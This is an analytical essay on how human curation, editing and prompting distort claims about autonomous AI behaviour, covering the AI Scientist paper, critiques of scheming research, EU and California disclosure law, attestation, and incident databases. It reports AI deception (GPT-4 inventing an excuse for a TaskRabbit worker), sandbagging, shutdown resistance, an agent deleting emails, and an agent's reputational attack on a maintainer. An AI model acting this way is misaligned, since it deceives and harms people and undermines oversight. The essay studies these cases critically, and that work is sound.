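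Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) stresses that the AI wrote every word and that people "merely" gave it a broad topic and picked three papers to submit. The company withdrew the successful paper as planned, so the workshop organisers never gave it a final review, and the company concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers thought the paper would very likely have been accepted.

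The technical report describes a larger human role than the announcement does. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report that the system first generated about twenty ideas. The team then rewrote the system's instructions to favour real-world uses such as farming and public health, and got about twenty more. They chose three of these forty or so ideas and ran the whole system several times on each. They then inspected the finished manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

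Nobody edited the code, results or text of the submitted papers, so the claim that the system wrote them seems sound. Yamada and colleagues call the remaining human role "meta-selection" and compare it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that without this selection the system would still have produced similar papers if they had run it enough times. Lu and colleagues likewise say that without filtering the same papers would have existed, along with others, at a higher total cost.

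This is a good defence of the accepted paper, because choosing it didn't change its text, but it doesn't work for the acceptance rate, because the team didn't submit the manuscripts it thought were weaker.

One acceptance from three papers is a success rate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 91 per cent, so the figure would mean little even without selection. The technical report doesn't give the number of runs for each idea. If there were five, and the team always recognised the best manuscript, correcting for picking the best of several lowers the rate to about 8 per cent per manuscript. With ten runs it would be 4 per cent. Choosing three ideas out of forty probably raised the apparent rate further.

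These corrections are too large if the team sometimes overlooked a better paper, which is quite possible. Yamada and colleagues examined the accepted paper's code and found that about 57 per cent of the test data overlapped with the training data, a serious flaw in an experiment on how well a model generalises.

The workshop also had a high acceptance rate, at 70 per cent. If each paper had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, a system that submitted three would get at least one accepted 49 per cent of the time. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and that they did not test how often it could.

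In EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the results "a bit misleading" because people had used their own judgement to pick papers that might be accepted. Judging which results are worth submitting is part of a researcher's job, so a claim to have automated the whole process should cover that judgement too.

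Lu and colleagues could have tested this with the automated reviewer they built, which predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. If the automated reviewer had chosen the three submissions, humans would have had no role at that stage, and the result would have been better evidence of full automation.

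Some retellings didn't mention that people had selected the papers. Learn Prompting's *Sakana AI's AI Scientist Creates a First-Ever Fully AI-Generated, Peer-Reviewed Publication* says the paper was "created entirely without human intervention". The Decoder did report that people had provided the topic and selected the most promising papers.

Developers can help by publishing the number of attempts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a later system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on it. It says the developers generated about ten ideas. Human reviewers removed some, and others failed to beat the original method. The report also cites a project that produced about 5,000 ideas, of which only 21, or 0.4 per cent, led to genuine innovations.

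### Lessons from ape language

The TaskRabbit story is one example in a wider argument by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They argue that research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, repeats mistakes from attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs from American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took this as evidence that apes could combine words to make new meanings. Nobody had calculated how often a fitting pair of signs would occur by chance among everything Washoe signed.

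The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he documented every interaction and counted the signs. Videos showed that researchers had been cueing Nim without realising it. One famous "sentence" of sixteen signs consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to papers that describe models as if they had beliefs and intentions when the results don't justify that description. They want stronger methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

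In several of the examples, researchers may have caused the behaviour themselves. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, then count it as resisting shutdown if it keeps working.

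For such cases, the paper suggests a harmless comparison in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between desserts about as often as between working and shutting down, the alarming part of the original result would have come from the story the researchers wrote. The test would show much less if the model wavered over desserts but never over shutdown.

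A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers publicly accepted much of this, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring propensity, since it is easy to instruct a model into almost any behaviour. A single demonstration can be enough to show capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls also matter less in red-teaming, where researchers look for failures in a system that is supposed never to misbehave, because a single failure shows that it can.

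The reply also defended the evaluators in the TaskRabbit case, who probably hadn't expected their example to attract so much attention or be misread so widely. Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated the argument about worst cases and answered that a single event may be random, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats, so researchers need to find out whether it happens again.

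The distinction between purposes is useful, but a single demonstration still needs a record of human help. The TaskRabbit run is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could make up an excuse to keep a task going, because the model wrote the excuse. Even if the login had succeeded, the run would be poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan its own way past a CAPTCHA, because a researcher supplied the decisive idea. Sakana's paper likewise shows that the system could write a paper reviewers liked, but not whether it could have picked that paper out from the others it wrote.

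The two sides disagree more sharply about the language used to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves offstage. The reply uses the same comparison to argue that if models play characters, and those characters have goals, then it makes sense to describe the characters' goals. The default assistant character matters especially, because it is the one most people interact with. Another commenter adds that researchers can't define deception without attributing beliefs to the deceiver.

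Cues are easier to find in tests of AI systems than in work with apes, because they are in text. Terrace spent long hours replaying videos to find cues that the trainers didn't know they were giving. In the TaskRabbit test, the researcher deliberately gave the cue as a line of text, which the published transcript marks in red. Less obvious cues, such as a false name or a scenario with only one way out, are also in the text of the prompt. If the developer has saved that text, someone else can remove the cue and run the test again.

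## What disclosure rules and customs ask for

Outsiders can check the TaskRabbit story because the evaluators chose to publish a transcript that marks where the researcher stepped in. Few laws would have required this. Most disclosure rules are about whether AI was involved, so an operator can obey them without disclosing how many drafts there were, who picked one or what an edit changed.

### Europe's labelling rule and its exemption

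The broadest of these rules is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Providers, who develop AI systems and release them or put them into service, must design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI. They must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that providers had until 2 December to add the marking to systems already on the market in August, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

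Many personas mix a model's replies with a person's. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a service that does this has to disclose which outputs came from the AI. This doesn't apply to outputs that a person properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation, but it does apply if a person only had the ability to step in.

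The Commission also expects an agent to disclose whom it acts for, and its examples include coding agents and social network bots. This would have helped Shambaugh, who could tell that MJ Rathbun was an AI but not whose it was. He would have known whom to complain to, but he still wouldn't have known what that person had typed.

Deployers, meaning those who use AI systems for anything beyond purely personal activity, have a separate duty to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission reads this exemption strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including checking the facts. A spell-check or cursory approval doesn't count, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI makes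 substantive changes after the review. The public must also be able to find contact details for whoever is responsible.

An operator who approves 97 per cent of drafts without reading them would therefore have to label the posts, and so would one who picks the most dramatic of twenty drafts without checking its facts. But if Pilchard's model writes every word of an article about the harbour, and an expert editor checks it, changes nothing and takes responsibility for it, the article needs no label. If the operator instead dictates the whole argument in a prompt and publishes the result unread, the article does need a label, although the operator contributed far more to it than the editor did to the harbour article.

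The label depends on whether someone checked the article, which makes sense if the aim is to have somebody answer for the facts. But readers can't use it to learn what the model did, because an unlabelled article may have been written by a person or by a model with a careful editor.

Many personas fall outside the rule. A hobbyist who runs Pilchard for fun has no duty to label its posts, although regular income from the account would make the activity professional. The rule also excludes fiction and short texts that communicate no knowledge, opinions or facts, so Pilchard's remarks about seaweed are probably exempt. Its complaint about the off switch is harder to classify because some readers took it as evidence in a public debate about AI.

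The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories commit to having policies for human review and editorial responsibility. These policies may lead publishers to keep better records of who approved what, even if readers never see those records.

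The code comes with three optional icons, which PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* lists as a basic one, "Fully AI-Generated" and "Partially AI-Modified". According to a summary by the law firm Philip Lee, "fully" means that the content has no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, while "partially" means that an AI altered something a person had already made. Only the basic icon fits Pilchard's post, because a person altered something an AI had made. A post that the operator dictated through a prompt could arguably carry the "fully" icon, since prompting doesn't count as human control, even though nearly all of the post's information would count as the operator's under Xie and colleagues' measure.

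### Bots, and people posing as bots

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an automated account, all or substantially all of whose actions or posts are not the result of a person.

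That definition depends on what people did, but it is unclear how it applies to curation. Pilchard's post was the result of a person in the sense that it wouldn't have appeared if the operator hadn't picked it, but it mostly wasn't if the test is who wrote the words. An operator who approved every post could argue that the account isn't a bot and needs no disclosure, while one who let the software post on its own could not. As with the European exemption, a person's involvement can remove the duty to disclose, so readers may get no disclosure in the cases where people did the most.

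Neither law is aimed at people who pass off their own work as an AI's, as some of Moltbook's users did and as Pilchard's operator did when answering replies by hand. Fraud law can apply if money is involved. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. The founder had told them the app used AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. According to the indictment, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

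How much of the work humans did was the central issue in the Nate case, because investors thought they were paying for automation. But the charge rests on what the founder allegedly told them. No general rule required Nate to publish how many purchases its staff handled, and an operator who calls a persona "autonomous" without giving figures leaves a prosecutor much less to test.

### What some people disclose anyway

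Voluntary schemes go further. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, staff interviewed the model about its preferences, and its answers expressed a wish to share its "musings, insights, or creative works". The staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed, which led to Claude's Corner, a newsletter of weekly essays. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that staff review each essay and post it by hand, don't edit it, and have a high bar for vetoing anything. They also planned to vary the prompts and context, for instance by showing the model its past essays or the news.

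Readers of Claude's Corner know more about the people behind it than readers of most personas do. They know that the model wrote the words and that staff chose the blog format. The terms don't give the number of drafts per essay or the number of essays staff have vetoed. Even rare vetoes could hide much of what the model writes on a subject that seldom comes up, such as criticism of Anthropic. Publishing the number of vetoes and the subject of each would show whether this has happened.

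Mathematicians have a similar problem with credit. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe results from Aletheia, a research agent built at Google DeepMind. They note that AI's proponents have obvious reasons to exaggerate, and that mathematicians now have one too, because overstating the AI's part brings a paper more attention. They propose grading each result on two scales. One runs from 0 to 4 for mathematical significance, and the other has three levels of autonomy:

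- H, where people produced the core of the mathematics and the AI's part was minor
- C, where both made an essential contribution
- A, where the AI produced the core without essential human intervention

If a conversation with an AI merely leads a mathematician to a key idea, the result counts as H, even if the work would not have happened without the conversation.

Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists in order what the person asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for one paper, on constants called eigenweights, lists three questions from a person, each followed by a fully correct solution from Aletheia. They grade that paper A. The card for a second paper, which they grade C, shows that a person asked for a harder extension of a result, Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and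 people worked out the details and found simpler proofs. People wrote the final text of both papers, on the principle that only a person can be accountable for a paper.

A card like this would have answered most questions about MJ Rathbun in a few lines. It has no row, however, for problems the AI failed to solve, so a reader who saw only a card with an A on it could easily overestimate how often Aletheia succeeds. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider effort in which, for most problems, Aletheia made no progress without help. Feng and colleagues do report this elsewhere in their article. They ran the agent on 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were able to grade 200 of its candidate solutions. Only 13 of those, or 6.5 per cent, were correct and answered the question as intended.

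Their agent attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems, once with each of two versions of the underlying model. Experts judged the better answer correct on six of the problems. Because the article lists both attempts, a reader can also work out that one version solved four and the other five, which the combined total alone would not show. OpenAI had also reported solutions to some of these problems, and according to Feng and colleagues it acknowledged human guidance without disclosing what the guidance was.

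The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author and made disclosure compulsory. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors rated the AI's involvement at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four bands, ranging from at least 95 per cent human to at least 95 per cent AI.

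| Authors' report | Complete submissions (253) | Accepted papers (48) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% AI at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half AI at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but the accepted figure represents only about seven papers. At the overall acceptance rate, about eleven of the almost entirely AI-produced submissions would have been accepted, and a shortfall of four could be due to chance. The second row hardly changes. People reported doing more in the early stages than in later ones, which fits the finding that users of coding agents make most of the planning decisions.

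The bands have the same weakness as Anthropic's figure for the espionage campaign. The checklist has no unit, so one author might count hours and another ideas. Authors also had a reason to report a high AI share at a conference for AI-led work. Asking about each stage separately is still clearly better than using a single label, because a person who chose the question and left everything else to the model can report that.

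A plain statement can be informative too. In *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026), the developers of a research system of that name write that people verified and edited the paper they produced with it before submitting it to a conference. They also say that this was the only paper they submitted, which rules out one kind of selection that affected Sakana's result.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates based on the user's role, which ranges from directing the agent to approving its actions to only observing. Such a certificate would describe how people are meant to use a system. Pilchard's operator directed, approved and observed within a week, so readers could learn little about any one post from a certificate for the account.

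| Rule or scheme | Human involvement | Rejected drafts or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | Matters only for deciding whether a duty applies | Not covered |
| California's bot law | Matters only for deciding whether an account is a bot | Not covered |
| Claude's Corner | General terms for review, editing and vetoes | No figures in the terms |
| Interaction cards | Step by step, with raw prompts | No row on the card |
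| Agents4Science checklist | Four bands at each of four stages | Not covered |

### An account that nobody could post to by hand

All of these schemes rely on people to describe their own part honestly. In an experiment called TEE_HEE, a team from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots tried to remove the need for that trust. They wanted to give an AI agent an account on X and prove that nobody else could use it. One of the cases they had in mind was Truth Terminal, whose followers had to take the operator's word for what the model wrote.

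The name comes from "trusted execution environment", or TEE, a sealed part of a processor where even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs. The makers gave the program inside the password to an email account that had no recovery options. The program checked this and replaced the password with one it generated inside the TEE. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the account to the sealed email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session. From then on the agent posted every thirty minutes, and its makers had no password they could use to post themselves.

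Outsiders can check this through remote attestation. The processor signs a certificate containing a hash of the running software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software is altered in any way. Anyone can compute the hash of the published code and compare the two. The program produced its certificate right after resetting the password and included the account's name, which ties the sealed software to that account. The announcement said "TODO" where it should have given the location of the certificate and two software images, though it linked to the code and a measurement elsewhere. Few followers were likely to make the comparison.

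If the hardware is sound and the published code does what its makers describe, the experiment rules out much of what Pilchard's operator did. Nobody could have written a post by hand, changed two words of a draft or refused a post about the weather. Few other methods can exclude selection, but here nobody could have picked from twenty drafts unless the code provided for it, and readers of the code would know if it did.

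The guarantee lasted seven days, after which the program revealed the passwords to the administrator so that the makers could recover the account. The makers also pointed out that they could stop the agent at any time by switching off the machine.

People also shaped the posts before the sealing. They chose the model, whose training data other people had chosen, and wrote the prompts and whatever served as a persona file. They could have tried fifty versions of that file in private and sealed in the one that produced the most startling posts. In an extreme case, the file could have dictated all 336 posts for the week. The attestation would still be valid, although anyone who read the file would see that the posts were scripted.

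The model also ran outside the TEE. The makers sent its input to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models, and trusted OpenRouter to run the right one. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that hardware attestation shows that an agent is running particular code, but a separate method is needed to show that a particular model produced a particular output.

Nous Research concludes that an AI without this kind of attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". That goes too far. An agent can run for months without interference and be unable to prove it, so a lack of proof doesn't settle whether people control it.

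Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, offer a more flexible method, in which each output comes with a proof that it matches the agent's declared set-up. For agents that use a commercial model over the internet, the proof can be a notarised record of the encrypted exchange with the model's provider. A request made this way typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The record would show that an operator had not invented or altered a post. But Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the person who controls the machine can still suppress outputs or disclose only some of them. An operator with twenty drafts, each with a valid proof, could publish one draft and its proof without revealing the other nineteen.

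### A minimum disclosure

The evidence on selection, editing and approval points to a short list of facts that would let readers judge a persona's behaviour.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of drafts for each post | A pick from twenty can make a rare subject look common |
| Who or what chose, and by what rule | Picking the most alarming draft and picking the least alarming have opposite effects |
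| Share of drafts refused and share edited, with the original of any edited post | Two changed words can reverse the meaning |
| Persona file with its history, the prompt, and the model version with any fine-tuning | People can influence a post before the first draft exists |
| Which logs exist and who may see them | Somebody has to be able to check the rest |

A note of a few lines would be enough for Pilchard's post. The operator would say that a fine-tuned model wrote twenty drafts after the prompt "post something about your day", that the operator picked the one about the off switch, and that the draft originally ended "I do not mind." A reader would then see that the resentment came from the edit. If the operator also said that they always pick a draft about the off switch when there is one, a researcher could use the feed to estimate how often the model's drafts are about that subject.

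Operators have to report the number of drafts for each post, because an average can hide a post that was picked from many. Suppose an account publishes twenty posts, nineteen from a single draft each and one picked from 81. The average is five drafts per post. If 1 per cent of the model's drafts are alarming, a set of five will include at least one alarming draft about 5 per cent of the time, but a set of 81 will include one about 56 per cent of the time. The post picked from 81 drafts is also the most likely to become famous. An operator who selects paragraph by paragraph, as janus did, would need to report the number of picks and the number of options at each.

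The selection rule matters even when no person applies it. Aletheia, for example, has a component that checks solutions and sends faulty ones back before anyone sees them. This selection isn't part of the human contribution, but it still makes the published work look better than the model's first attempts.

Privacy is the best reason not to publish everything. Prompts and memory files may contain an operator's personal details or messages from people who never agreed to their publication. Counts contain very little of this, and an operator can publish them under a pseudonym. The persona file is more sensitive because some operators put facts about themselves in it, but they could black out those lines and say so. The full logs can stay private unless a serious dispute arises, in which case a court or an auditor trusted by both sides could read them.

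Keeping these records takes little effort if the software does the counting. Twenty drafts of 2 kilobytes each come to 40 kilobytes per post, so an account with ten posts a day would produce about 146 megabytes of drafts in a year, which fits easily on a phone. Few operators would keep notes by hand for long. Agent software would probably have to keep the records by default, since few of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed kept logs. A joke account with forty followers hardly needs such records. They matter much more for an account that people cite as evidence about AI, or one whose posts move the price of something its operator owns.

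The hardest problem is that operators can lie. An operator can generate twenty drafts in another window, paste in the last and report only one. They can also rewrite the log afterwards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that anyone who controls the machine can do this with ordinary software records. Publishing a hash of each day's log would expose later changes, because the altered log would no longer match the hash, but it wouldn't reveal drafts that were never logged.

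Combining the technical methods could reveal more of the selection. If sealed software numbered every draft and printed the number on the post, a post numbered 20 that followed one numbered 1 would reveal eighteen missing drafts. An operator could still hide drafts by running a second copy of the agent, unless only one copy held the account password, as in TEE_HEE. The count would still leave out private rehearsals before the launch.

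Nobody will set up anything that elaborate for most accounts, so readers will have to rely on the operator's statement. Even if the operator has a reason to lie, a detailed statement is more useful than a vague one because it is easier to disprove. A single leaked log could disprove "one draft per post and no edits", whereas "It runs by itself" can mean almost anything.

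## What wrong attribution does to incident reports and risk estimates

When an AI persona harms somebody, other people have to record the cause, often before the operator has said anything. Researchers count these records, regulators read them, and developers use them to decide what to fix. A mistake about who was responsible for one post can therefore end up in statistics about how AI systems behave.

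### How incident records describe the cause

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, covers the agent MJ Rathbun in *Incident 1373*. According to the entry's title, the agent "Allegedly Published" a personalised post about a matplotlib maintainer. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use such words for claims that rest on a source's allegation, because the database records public allegations and doesn't judge them.

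That is sensible, but "allegedly" doesn't show which part is in doubt. The dispute is about whether the agent decided to write the post, but a reader could just as easily think it is about whether the post appeared on the agent's blog, which nobody disputes. The description below the title attributes the word "autonomous" to Shambaugh, whose blog also supplied four of the entry's six reports. A fifth is Ars Technica's retraction of its article.

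The editors also had to name a deployer, which the guide defines as the person or organisation that selected, operated or authorised the system. They listed both the unknown operator and MJ Rathbun itself. The persona also appears among the implicated systems, so the entry presents it as both a deployed system and one of its own deployers. Under the current guide, a system belongs only in the systems field, and the editors may well correct this. The entry has no main field for who decided on the harmful action.

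A curated persona easily qualifies for the database. The guide's test is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. Its definition of an AI system can include human operators. The guide also treats misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident, so an editor doesn't have to choose just one.

People who count incidents usually have to choose an attribution. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted 109 new entries into eleven groups and put the MJ Rathbun incident among seven failures of agents and other workflow software, separate from the adversarial uses of AI. If the operator ordered the attack, the incident belongs with the adversarial uses. The group of failures is so small that correcting this one attribution would cut it by a seventh, to six.

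The AI Risk Repository at MIT classifies risks by cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines three values for "entity": AI, if the risk is due to an AI system's decision or action; human, if it is due to a person's; and other, which includes ambiguous cases. "Intent" depends on whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows how software classified 988 incidents using these categories.

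| Entity | Incidents | Intent | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | Unintentional | 560 |
| Human | 281 | Intentional | 416 |
| Other | 8 | Other | 12 |

"Other" would suit most curated personas, but it contains only 0.8 per cent of the incidents. It's hard to believe the main cause was clear in all the rest. The share may be this low partly because the definition is based on which entity a source *presents* as the main cause. If a newspaper reports that an AI acted alone, "AI" is the correct code even if the newspaper is wrong.

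The two categories can also mix a person's part with a machine's. At least 127 incidents must be coded both "AI" and "intentional", because at most 289 of the 416 intentional incidents were coded "human" or "other". The page's example of intentional risk is an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the intention was the programmer's. Someone who read those 127 incidents as harms that AI systems meant to cause would be over-attributing.

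The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader definition. techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) gives the draft version, in which an AI incident is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm from a persona fits this definition whether the operator or the model caused it, because "use" covers the operator and "malfunction" covers the model. Classifying an event as an incident therefore does not show which of them caused it.

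The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. The OECD kept 29 of 88 possible criteria and made seven of them mandatory, including a description of the incident. A reporter could use the description to explain that an operator picked an AI's post from twenty drafts, but free text is hard to compare across thousands of reports.

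The OECD also runs a monitor that sorts news coverage into events. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each event gets the most common label among its articles, so if two of three articles describe a hazard and one describes an incident, the event is labelled a hazard. The same rule would work badly for attribution. If nine outlets repeated a claim that an agent acted alone and a tenth found the operator's instructions, the event would be attributed to the agent alone.

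TIME reports that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. An attack on one volunteer's reputation would probably not qualify, and neither would the price swings that followed Truth Terminal's posts.

If a persona caused an incident serious enough to report, the developer would struggle to explain it. A developer may have every draft its model wrote without knowing which one the operator published or what the operator changed. MJ Rathbun's operator had also split the agent's work between several companies' models. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) puts the EU reporting deadlines at between 2 and 15 days, and MJ Rathbun's operator took six days just to come forward. A first report would therefore often have to leave the cause open.

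Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for when a country should raise an AI incident with other countries. Such criteria would need to allow for doubt about the cause, since a flaw in a widely used model concerns every country where people use it, while one operator's campaign may concern only some of them.

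### An incident count from posted transcripts

Official reports and news stories miss most of what users see, so in a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for conversations with AI systems that users had posted. They looked for scheming and related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

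| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search and had an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

About three-quarters of the incidents, 516, scored 5. That score means a transcript or screenshot makes scheming-related behaviour more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Thirty incidents scored 7 or more. MJ Rathbun's attack was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

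The researchers knew that people stage and edit such material. They instructed the scoring model to give zero to posts without a transcript and to most jokes and promotions. Behaviour that a user had engineered also scored zero, unless the AI had gone further than the prompt required. Long role-play about sentience or "breaking free" didn't count as credible evidence, so Pilchard's post about the off switch would almost certainly have failed. They also told the model to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

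These filters probably catch crude fakes but are much weaker against a careful person, because the model assesses a post by what the user chose to include. A screenshot of an agent's shocking reply can leave out the instruction that asked for it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues prefer links to shared chats, which they say nobody can doctor. A link is good evidence that the conversation took place, but the user may have started many others before getting one worth posting.

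Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for such a subjective task, but the experts saw the same posts as Claude, so a well-staged transcript could have fooled all three.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters with 183,420 posts. In the first month, about 0.2 per cent of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so the false-alarm rate that month can't have been higher. False alarms would account for about 367 of the 895 high-scoring posts, or 41 per cent, if the rate was that high throughout, and for 4 per cent if it was a tenth as high. A test on 52 posts is too small to distinguish between these rates.

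Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while screened posts grew only 1.7 times. A constant false-alarm rate wouldn't explain the difference. Models may have become more prone to scheming, but people also began running many more agents in those months, partly because of OpenClaw, and they may have become more eager to post about what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring propensity would require knowing how often a model could have schemed and didn't, and nobody outside the companies has that number.

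Counting incidents was also difficult. The researchers counted 112 posts about one OpenClaw agent that had deleted a user's emails as a single incident, but counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. By their own description, one of those five was a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two were later reports of incidents already counted. Three extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers checked only groups of three or more posts by hand, so they may have missed similar errors.

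Their treatment of MJ Rathbun shows how much an attribution can depend on the operator's word. They write that further investigation appears to point to misalignment rather than malicious prompting, and they cite the persona file that the operator shared. Shambaugh, who investigated the case far more closely, put the chance that a person was behind it at 25 per cent. If that much doubt remains about the top-scoring incident, there may be more about a typical one, which nobody has investigated beyond a screenshot.

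Later counts have been presented less cautiously than the study's. In August, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) summarised figures from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, which also paid for the study's prototype. The Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The study had counted 319 in the month to 12 March, so either the number fell sharply in the spring and then recovered, or the method changed. According to the AI-generated explanation on OECD's monitor, the news article "clearly describes multiple realized harms caused by AI systems". Shaffer Shane and colleagues had warned that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any individual case.

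### Correcting a count for wrong labels

If researchers know how often their labels are wrong, they can correct a count without finding out which labels are wrong. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect screening tests, using a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 reports about AI personas and labels 15 per cent of them "model acted alone". The label's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of autonomous cases that get the label, which falls when the analyst under-attributes behaviour to the model. Specificity is the share of all other cases that don't get the label, which falls when the analyst over-attributes behaviour to the model.

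If t is the true share of autonomous cases, the observed share is

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate is 0.05/0.7, or about 7 per cent, less than half the observed rate. About 71 of the 1,000 reports describe a model that acted alone, and the analyst finds 57 of them. The analyst also wrongly gives the label to 93 of the other 929, so most of the 150 labels are wrong, even though the analyst judges nine out of ten human-influenced cases correctly.

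When autonomous cases are rare, specificity matters most because it applies to the non-autonomous cases, which are a much larger group. The next table keeps the observed rate at 15 per cent and sensitivity at 0.8.

| Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 18% |

In the last row, the true rate is higher than the observed one because the analyst misses more autonomous cases than they wrongly label as autonomous. If specificity is below 0.85, the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed error rates can't be right for these data.

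To measure specificity, the analyst needs cases where somebody knows what the operator did. If the analyst correctly classifies 45 of 50 such cases with human involvement, the estimated specificity is 0.9. But the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.78 to 0.97, so the true rate of autonomous cases could be between 0 and 15 per cent. Even fifty well-documented cases would be hard to find for AI personas.

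Nobody has published these error rates for the main databases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, and says that the tracker's developers have made spot checks but not completed a systematic validation. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that compared the model with expert consensus on ten incidents. Ten incidents are enough to find gross faults, but a classifier that is right only 75% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

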